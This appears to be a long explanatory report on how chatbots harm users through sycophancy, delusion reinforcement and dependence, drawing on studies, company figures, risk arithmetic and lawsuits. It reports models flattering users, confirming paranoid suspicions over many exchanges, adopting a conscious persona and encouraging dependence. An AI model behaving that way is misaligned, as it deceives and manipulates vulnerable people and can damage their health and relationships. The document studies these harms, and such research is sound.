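Training a chatbot to be warmer, like training it on user ratings, can make it more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a friendlier, more empathetic style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from a small open one to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

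The researchers tested the models on questions with verifiable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before the training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The training raised them by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user's message stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London"), the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points.

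To test whether any further training would have this effect, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These versions did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates between 13 points lower and 3 points higher.

Four of the five warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as before. An assessor who tested only how the models respond to someone trying to make a weapon would see no difference between the warm and original versions.

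Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not make a given reply more persuasive. That result concerns how readers react to a reply, so it is compatible with the *Nature* finding that warm models write bad replies more often. The *Nature* experiments mostly used factual questions rather than personal advice, although the researchers report early evidence that warm models also endorse users too readily when giving advice. Commercial developers may avoid part of the effect by using more careful training methods. The cause is also uncertain. People often soften the truth to be kind, so the text that models learn from may link warmth with agreement, and human raters may have rewarded that link.

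### How far newer models have improved

Most of the 11 models in the *Science* study are now old, and developers say that newer ones flatter less. OpenAI has said that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds from its predecessor's level, according to Digital Trends, which summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report of October 2026. OpenAI also reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. This measures crisis handling, and a model could score well on it while still siding with any user who describes a quarrel.

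Anthropic has measured sycophancy in conversations about relationships, a subject closer to the quarrels discussed above. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, the company said its chatbot Claude behaved sycophantically in 25% of these conversations and in 38% of those about spirituality. It described the two subjects as exceptions among the areas of personal guidance it examined. Both companies measured their own products by their own definitions, so their figures cannot be compared with each other or with the 51% on the Reddit posts.

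Independent tests have mostly looked at a more dangerous kind of agreement, in which a chatbot supports a user's delusions. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a study from the City University of New York and King's College London, tested five models using a conversation with "Lee", a fictional user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. A researcher had played Lee in 116 turns with GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Each model answered a set of test prompts after receiving none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, and human raters scored the answers on ten kinds of behaviour.

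GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tested as high-risk and tended to do worse as the conversation history grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant tested as low-risk and intervened more firmly as it grew. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o release of May 2024, not the version OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, so undoing that update did not restore a safe model. In the history itself, which dates from September 2025, GPT-5, the model for which OpenAI claimed the two-thirds reduction, took on a name and a persona, claimed an emerging consciousness and helped Lee collect evidence for his delusion.

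Other independent work also finds partial improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a Princeton-led audit, found that in the chat interface GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but that the updated models still behaved badly to a substantial degree. One rater noted that GPT-5 could redirect a user and feed the delusion in the same sentence. Models also behaved differently in the chat interface than in the developer interface that most automated tests use, so test scores may not reflect how the models behave for the public. Digital Trends reports, without giving figures, that the nonprofit research lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

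Differences between companies remain large. *DelusionEval* (2026), published in August, found that three recent Claude models endorsed delusions at rates of 12 to 15%, compared with 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 62% for Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The test draws on transcripts from only 18 users, so the ranking is more informative than the exact rates. Unlike GPT-5.2 in the New York and London study, GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it had more of the earlier conversation.

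Whether agreement does harm also depends on what the user believes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that when open-source models validated a deluded user, 73 to 81% of the replies were unsafe, compared with 28 to 38% when the user was distressed but not deluded. Counting how often a model agrees, without considering what it agrees with, would miss this difference.

These independent tests give good reason to think that some developers have greatly reduced the most dangerous kinds of agreement with users, but none of them repeats the Reddit experiment on the newest models. For an ordinary quarrel, where the user is neither deluded nor in crisis, the nearest recent figure is Anthropic's self-reported 25%.

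### A developer that knows

OpenAI did not intend to damage anyone's friendships. Its rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April update, and it withdrew the update within days. But developers have since been able to read about the feedback loop between user approval and sycophancy in OpenAI's own account and in *Science*, so a company that still trains its models on user approval can no longer say that the result is a surprise.

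Criminal law recognizes degrees of fault between malice and accident. The American Model Penal Code, for instance, distinguishes people who cause harm purposely, knowingly, recklessly (by consciously ignoring a serious risk) and negligently (by failing to notice a risk they should have noticed). The April release looks most like negligence. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but had no test for it when it decided to go ahead with the release.

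One way to tell purpose from knowledge is to ask whether the plan would still succeed if the harm did not occur. The weapon-maker's plan fails if nobody dies, while the chatbot company's plan works at least as well if every user makes up with the friend and comes back with another question. By this test, the company does not intend the broken friendships, even if it knows about them.

A company that keeps its model agreeable because agreeable models retain users does intend the flattery itself, since telling people they were right is its means of keeping them. Whether it also intends harm depends on whether a comforting falsehood about someone's own conduct wrongs them in itself or only if it leads to a loss. OpenAI's account describes a misreading of user feedback rather than such a plan, and Cheng and colleagues claim only that companies lack a reason to stop.

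Knowing that a product will hurt some people is not usually enough to condemn its maker. Car companies know that some of their customers will die in crashes, and the usual question is whether they took reasonable care. For sycophancy, the answer depends on how serious the harm is, how hard it would be to reduce and what users would lose. The seriousness of the harm is largely unmeasured. Nicholls and colleagues argue that the failure is preventable because two models from different companies resisted Lee's delusions. Luke Nicholls said in a comment reported by PC Gamer that "there's no longer an excuse" for releasing models that reinforce delusions so readily. That argument is weaker for everyday flattery, which is harder to define and which some users in Noshin and colleagues' study valued.

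Basing responsibility on knowledge alone would also give companies a reason not to test for sycophancy, since a developer that never measures it can always say that it did not know. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require behavioural audits before release, which would make it harder to claim ignorance.

Intent matters to a risk assessor mainly because it makes an attacker adapt when a safeguard blocks him. The feedback loop behind sycophancy can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. A developer that stops training on thumbs ratings may find that the model becomes sycophantic again through training for warmth, through memory, or through a habit of choosing whichever update people use most. Fixing one cause is therefore not enough, and the developer has to keep measuring how often the released model agrees when it should not. The developer is in a far better position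 to do this than anyone tracking a weapon-maker, because it has the model and the conversations and can change both the training and the product.

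## Rare serious outcomes among millions of users

A developer that measures how often its chatbot agrees when it should not will know its rate of bad replies, but not how many people those replies hurt. For the weapon-maker, the assessor could follow one man from the idea to the release. When millions of sincere users each run a small risk, four terms replace his path:

expected harm per year = people exposed × risky interactions per person per year × chance that a risky interaction leads to harm × severity of the harm

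Suppose a million people each have 100 conversations a year with a chatbot, and 1 conversation in 1,300 is risky. That makes about 77,000 risky conversations a year. If 1 in 1,000 of them leads to a serious injury, there are about 77 serious injuries a year. If 1 in 100,000 does, the expected number is less than one.

Companies know the first term, the number of users, well. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends. Companies estimate the second term by having AI models classify conversations, and the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The third term is a guess, and depending on its value, the estimate can be 77 injuries or less than one. A death is clearly severe, but there is no agreed way to weigh a lost friendship against it. The assessor still has to subtract the baseline from the result.

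Exposure also depends on more than the number of users. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% of them chat for more than three hours straight, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. If long conversations are the dangerous ones, the average is a poor measure of the risk. What people talk about matters too. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites a survey in which 24% of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health purposes. Exposure can also grow without new users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time.

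### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contained

The best public estimate of the second term comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot led by Anthropic researchers. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week of consumer use in December 2025. AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, leaving 110,233. It also filtered out those in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study excludes the people that attacker-based threat models focus on.

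Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion:

- *Reality distortion*: the user may come away with false beliefs. In severe cases Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts.
- *Value judgment distortion*: the user hands moral judgments over to Claude. In severe cases this is systematic, as with a user who trusts only Claude's ethical guidance.
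- *Action distortion*: the user lets Claude make decisions, or write words, that ought to express the user's own values. In severe cases this extends to many decisions across different parts of life.

A single quarrel with a friend could involve all three. Claude might agree that the friend has been plotting against the user, call the friend "toxic", and write a message ending the friendship, which the user sends unchanged.

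Sharma and colleagues mostly rated *potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, judgments or actions. A transcript rarely shows what the user values or did next. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs in the same conversation that the distortion had happened, such as regret or a step the user had taken because of a false belief. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of the study, all given as shares of conversations.

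| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and roughly 720 showed signs of actual distortion, or one for every ten. For action distortion, the ratio was closer to one for every fifty. These ratios don't supply the missing third term, because they cover any belief or action that went wrong, with consequences ranging from a cancelled subscription to a broken relationship or legal trouble. Sharma and colleagues think the counts are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets sending a message seldom tells the chatbot. However, they could check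 the classifiers for these signs against only a handful of known examples.

Reality distortion most often came from sycophantic validation, and next from unwarranted precision about things nobody can know. Claude rarely invented things. The most frequent subject was what a third person was thinking. In one group of severe cases, Claude answered users' suspicions with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, while the users' accounts of who was persecuting them grew. Users usually invited these responses with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and few pushed back on the answer. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because people also give up their own judgment voluntarily.

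The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle (about 9.5% according to Anthropic's chart) had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was close to zero for software development, which made up around 40% of conversations. An overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly talks to Claude about their marriage.

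Sharma and colleagues also rated four *amplifying factors*, conditions that might make distortions more likely but are not distortions themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe "authority projection", in which users treat Claude as a master or a deity, in 1 in 3,900. As each factor became more severe, both the potential for distortion and signs of actual distortion generally became more common. This correlation could arise partly because people in a crisis bring up the subjects on which chatbots do worst.

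At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. Sharma and colleagues made this calculation to convey the scale, but they expect rates to vary substantially between companies because models and users differ.

### A rise without a known cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but it still appeared in fewer than 10% of the rated conversations.

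The new models may have contributed to the increase, which came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rate rose over several months, and a change caused by the release alone should have appeared at once. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different set of people may have started leaving ratings.

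A better model could raise the measured rate even if the troubling conversations stayed the same. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are troubling and 400 are complaints about plain errors. If a better model cuts the error complaints to 100, the 50 troubling conversations make up 7.1% of the total instead of 5%. Sharma and colleagues think several of these explanations likely apply at once, and they do not claim to separate them.

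The ratings are also relevant to the feedback loop behind sycophancy. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's words against their own values, often with regret. But it was above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users have recognized, but not delusions, which users by definition haven't recognized.

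To see whether training would reinforce the problem, the researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models. They had Opus write 3,600 conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then picked the answer the preference model scored highest, choosing from more and more candidates to imitate training the chatbot harder on that score. The share of selected answers that took over the user's judgment barely changed.

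This result is milder than the thumbs ratings would suggest, since a model trained on those alone might well learn to take over more. But it isn't very reassuring, because training on this score would leave the existing rate unchanged. The prompts were also artificial, and the AI grader was noisy. It sometimes judged the same advice differently because one version ended with something like "but you know best".

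### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of weekly ChatGPT users, rather than conversations, show three kinds of warning sign. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated the totals for 800 million weekly users.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
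|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so their totals cannot be added. The lower count of 490,000 in the *International AI Safety Report* was based on 700 million users. With 900 million users and the same rates, the counts would be 630,000 in one category and 1.35 million in each of the other two. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates, and it warned in 2025 that its estimates might change substantially as its methods and users changed.

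These numbers describe the user's state, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. They are closest to Anthropic's figure for vulnerability and are not comparable to its rates of distortion. For example, a person with mania who gets a sensible answer and goes to a doctor is counted among the 560,000. OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 produced fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards than the August 2025 version did. The reduction was 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and in those about suicide, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. If so, the number of people in distress may have stayed the same while the number of risky interactions fell sharply.

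What counts as a bad reply is uncertain. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether responses were acceptable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

### Conversations, people and years

A rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations does not say how many people it affects. Take users who each have 100 conversations a year. If every conversation carries the same independent risk, the share of users who have at least one bad conversation in a year is

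1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^100 ≈ 7.4%

If all the bad conversations instead fall on 1% of users, each of those users has between seven and eight a year. Among a million users, the first case means about 74,000 people are affected, nearly all of them once or twice, while the second means 10,000 people are affected repeatedly. Anthropic's data, which come from single conversations, are consistent with both cases.

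Whether harmful replies are concentrated on a few users or spread across many matters because harm may depend on repetition. Someone told once that a neighbour is probably spying on her may forget it by the next day, but someone told eight times may move house. If a single reply can cause the harm, as it might for a person in a suicidal crisis, the same number of harmful replies endangers more people when spread across more users.

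OpenAI's figures suggest that messages with signs of psychosis or mania are somewhat concentrated among a smaller group of users. If the average user sends 25 messages a week, an assumption made for illustration, and the 0.01% of messages with these signs were scattered at random, they would come from about 0.25% of users. OpenAI found these signs in 0.07% of users, which implies between three and four such messages per affected person. Rounding makes this estimate rough, but some bunching is expected because an illness persists from one message to the next.

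The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. Over a year, it is still 0.07%, or 560,000 people, if the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, but about 3.6%, or 29 million, if they are different people each week. Epidemiologists avoid this ambiguity by counting new cases per *person-year* (one person observed for one year, or two people for six months each), which requires following the same users over time. Sharma and colleagues recommend looking at several conversations by the same person, and Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and so may miss patterns that develop gradually.

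### When most alarms are false

Both companies depend on classifiers, and a classifier that looks excellent can do badly when what it looks for is rare. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,300 is dangerous, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

Of 1.3 million conversations, 1,000 are real cases, and the classifier catches 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other 1,299,000, which adds 1,299 false alarms. Only about 41% of the 2,199 flagged conversations are real cases, and the apparent rate is 1 in 591, more than twice the true rate of 1 in 1,300. On a test set in which half the conversations were dangerous, 99.9% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

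OpenAI illustrates the same problem in a footnote with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations.

It is hard to say how badly this affects Anthropic's figures. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus with one human rater on 350 ratings from 50 conversations, deliberately including many that looked severe. The two gave the same rating 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The paper does not report sensitivity or specificity for "severe" ratings, and the headline rate depends on both.

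Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in roughly 1,140 conversations. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 200 of the 110,233 conversations it read, about 550 of the severe ratings, nearly half, would be mistakes. In a separate check, the first screening step also made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. More human labels would resolve some of this uncertainty. If a person checked 600 harmless conversations that had passed the screen and found that Opus had rated none of them severe, its false alarm rate would very probably be under 1 in 200. But the researchers did not read ordinary users' conversations, and they took their human-rated examples from conversations that users had chosen to send in with a rating.

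How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how it responds to an alarm. Showing a helpline number to 1,299 people who don't need it does little harm, but closing their accounts or calling the police would harm them.

### Many people at low risk

If companies concentrate on the users in most danger, they could miss most of the cases. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, pointed out in the 1980s that this often happens in disease prevention, because a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk.

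Suppose 10,000 of a million users are in some kind of crisis, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of serious harm from the chatbot. The other 990,000 each have a 1 in 20,000 chance. The first group would have about 10 cases a year and the second about 50, although each person in the first is 20 times as likely to be harmed. A safeguard that fully protected users in crisis would prevent about 10 of the 60 cases, while retraining the model to halve everyone's risk would prevent about 30.

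Rose called the difficulty with the second approach the *prevention paradox*, meaning that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer almost nothing to each person in it. An ordinary user would never notice their risk falling from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, but would notice the chatbot's new bluntness in every conversation.

With 99 ordinary users for each one in crisis, ordinary users account for more cases only if people in crisis are less than 99 times as likely to come to harm. If the risk for people in crisis were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, they would account for 100 cases, compared with 50 among ordinary users, and targeted protection would be the better choice. Nobody has measured either risk. Distortion rises steeply with severe vulnerability and attachment, which suggests that the problem is concentrated. However, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting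 Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports anecdotal evidence that people with no previous mental health condition can also develop delusions while using chatbots.

OpenAI sends sensitive conversations to safer models and has made crisis hotlines easier to reach, which helps the people it can identify. It has also retrained ChatGPT's default model and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

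Targeting works only if the company can find the people at risk. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that the nonprofit Common Sense Media had tested the teenage version of ChatGPT with more than a dozen accounts, and that parents often received alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders late or not at all. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of history on such topics. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, because linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours and much of the testing may have finished by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. The test is too small to give a failure rate, but it suggests that the alerts may miss a teenager whose first conversation on the subject is already an emergency.

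### Lawsuits and case reports

The most serious outcomes have become known one at a time, through families, courts and journalists. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son over several months before his suicide. Mills Rodrigo describes a 76-year-old retiree who never came home from a trip to New York to "visit" an AI persona made by Meta, and a father of three who became convinced that he had found a major threat to Canada's national security. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, ChatGPT users describe their own delusions.

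Digital Trends reports that by October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* had counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in the previous year. Other companies' models were also involved in some of the cases. At least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o. Digital Trends adds that these links do not establish that a chatbot caused any particular incident.

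Unlike the prevalence studies, case reports show that the worst outcomes are at least possible. They also show the order of events over weeks or months, which a study of single conversations cannot. They can suggest what to measure as well, and because so many of them involve very long conversations, developers now test for these separately. A lawsuit can reveal more than a newspaper report because it can force a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents.

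Dividing seven suicides by 800 million weekly users gives about 1 in 114 million, which is not a meaningful estimate of the risk. The seven are only the cases that reporters were able to find, and a case reaches them only if someone looks through the dead person's conversations, suspects the chatbot, and is willing to talk or sue. The right denominator is just as unclear, since it might be everyone who used GPT-4o or only the people who talked to it for hours about wanting to die. The figure also doesn't account for suicides a chatbot may have helped prevent, such as by persuading someone to phone a friend, because those don't lead to lawsuits.

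Doctors can sometimes establish a cause from case reports alone. In the early 1960s they connected the sedative thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, partly because such defects were otherwise rare. But suicide and psychosis have many causes and were common long before chatbots existed, so even a complete list of people who died after long conversations with chatbots would include some who would have died anyway.

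## Dependence and skill loss in the individual user

A chatbot could also harm someone gradually, without a single conversation that looks dangerous. Suppose that for two years a woman asks a chatbot about every quarrel she has, and every reply is sensible. By the end she no longer calls her sister for advice, and she feels uneasy answering a difficult message without consulting the chatbot first.

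Large samples of conversations are badly suited to detecting dependence or skill loss in individual users. For a study of emotional support, Anthropic drew about 4.5 million Claude conversations at random from two weeks in April 2025. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), no category of emotional conversation contained more than 1.15 conversations per user. That keeps a few heavy users from dominating the results, but it also means that the same person rarely appears twice. In conversations with at least six messages from the user, people's tone typically ended slightly more positive than it began, but a user's tone might improve in every conversation while she lost touch with her sister.

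Researchers therefore have to follow individual people over time. They measure how lonely, attached or skilled someone is, record how much that person uses a chatbot over weeks or years, then measure them again and compare them with people who used it less. This takes longer than reading transcripts, and some participants always drop out.

### Reliance and dependence

*Reliance* means counting on something to do a job, as people count on glasses or a calculator. It does not always lead to dependence, in which people struggle to stop using it or lose something of their own. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower term, *emotional* dependence, which involves craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings.

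What happens when a chatbot is unavailable distinguishes reliance from dependence better than hours of use do. An accountant might use a chatbot all day and return to his old spreadsheets without much regret if the service closed, while someone else might use it for ten minutes a day and be unable to reply to her sister without it. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, but the estimate is based on their messages, so it cannot show how many of them could stop.

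Questionnaires do not always separate dependence from ordinary reliance. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, examines the scales that researchers use. One item reads "I rely too much on AI chatbots", which a conscientious person might agree with after light use. Another reads "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots", which is much closer to dependence. Very few participants used chatbots for company, yet the researchers saw emotional effects. A study limited to companion apps would therefore miss some cases.

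Even clear distress can be hard to interpret. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, one participant told the chatbot that confiding in it made them sad because "it feels like I have no one else". The chatbot may have displaced this person's friends, or they may have had none to begin with. Telling which would require a record of their life before and after they began using it.

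### How the same hours can do different amounts of harm

Suppose 1,000 people spend a total of 10,000 minutes a day with a chatbot. They might each spend 10 minutes, or 100 of them might spend 82 minutes while the other 900 spend 2. The average is the same, but the number of people who become seriously lonely because of the chatbot depends on the dose-response relation. Here are three possibilities, with invented numbers:

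- *Proportional*: every daily minute adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's yearly risk.
- *Harmless below a threshold*: the first 30 minutes a day add nothing, and every minute after that adds 0.1 points.
- *U-shaped*: a little use helps, perhaps by giving an isolated person some company. Each of the first 10 minutes lowers the risk by 0.1 points, and every minute after that raises it by 0.1 points.

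| Dose-response relation | Everyone uses 10 minutes | 100 people use 82 minutes, 900 use 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 extra cases | 10 extra cases |
| Harmless below 30 minutes | None | About 5 extra cases |
| U-shaped, best at 10 minutes | 10 fewer cases | About 4 extra cases |

Under the threshold model, each heavy user is 52 minutes over the limit and has an added risk of 5.2 percentage points, which leads to about 5 extra cases among the 100 heavy users. Under the U-shaped model, the heavy users' risk rises by 6.2 percentage points, which leads to about 6 extra cases, while the small benefit to light users prevents about 2.

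If harm is proportional to time spent, an assessor needs only the total hours, and cutting a minute of use helps equally whoever cuts it. If harm begins only above a threshold, a daily limit of 30 minutes would prevent all of it without inconveniencing the 900 people who already use less than that. If the relation is U-shaped, persuading everyone to halve their use could do damage. For example, if use is spread evenly, cutting each person's 10 minutes to 5 would halve the benefit.

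Besides minutes of use, the dose could be measured by the number of decisions a person hands over to a chatbot, or by how much the chatbot acts like a friend.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and conversation (any subject, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

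On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes may reflect the season rather than ChatGPT use. At equal daily use, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text, though these advantages faded with longer use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but also slightly less dependent than people who could choose any subject.

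Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, socialized less, and reported more problematic use. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the chatbot and the topic but participants chose how long to talk. Their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28, with a mean of 5.3. A marriage that began to fail in the second week could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that cannot remove the effect of later events.

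The comparison between voice and text has a related weakness. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. Comparing people with equal usage therefore matches fairly keen text users with average voice users, which undoes some of the randomization.

To test whether heavy AI use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign participants different amounts of use. Assigning an hour a day is hard to justify if it might harm people, but researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users to cut down.

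### Varying how friendly the chatbot is

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomized how strongly a model tried to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or talking about itself, rather than how long people used it. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, using a *steering vector*, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. The versions ranged from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's normal behaviour) to +1 (most eager for a relationship). The 2,028 participants, all British adults, each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

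At the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and their sadness grew faster over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that researchers also see in addiction.

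About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. The estimate rises to one in 11 when people who discussed emotional subjects with the relationship-seeking version are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. Per million users, that would be about 43,000 and 91,000 additional people. These numbers are large, but the outcome is mild, since feeling sadder at the end of a conversation is less serious than being unable to stop using the chatbot.

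Attachment peaked at +0.5 and was lower at +1, a dose-response curve unlike the three above. The friendliness at +1 seems to have put people off. A developer who tested only the normal version and an extreme one could miss the worst setting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was equivalent to about +0.28, not far below the +0.5 peak.

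After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. Comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation suggests that the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. The researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one, so they could not establish the effect of repetition.

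### Longer studies and evidence of benefit

Four weeks is a short time to study a habit that may take years to form. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to continue, and those with more intensive use at the second survey had lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this association. The effect was small. Use one standard deviation higher at the start was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

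The researchers measured later use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so low well-being may have led people to stay home and talk to the app. Also, 63% of the original group did not return. The study understates the harm if the people who did worst were too unhappy to respond, and overstates it if people who had happily moved on ignored the invitation.

Randomized studies of chatbot companionship mostly find little harm or benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better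 than the diary. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a 21-day trial with 183 people, a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

Chatbots designed to improve mental health have done better. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested a well-being app called Flourish on students at three American institutions for six weeks and reported favourable results. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and the comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the benefit may come from being offered help at all. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial with a stricter comparison,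 in which distressed students who used a conversational AI platform were less anxious after 12 weeks than students in face-to-face group therapy.

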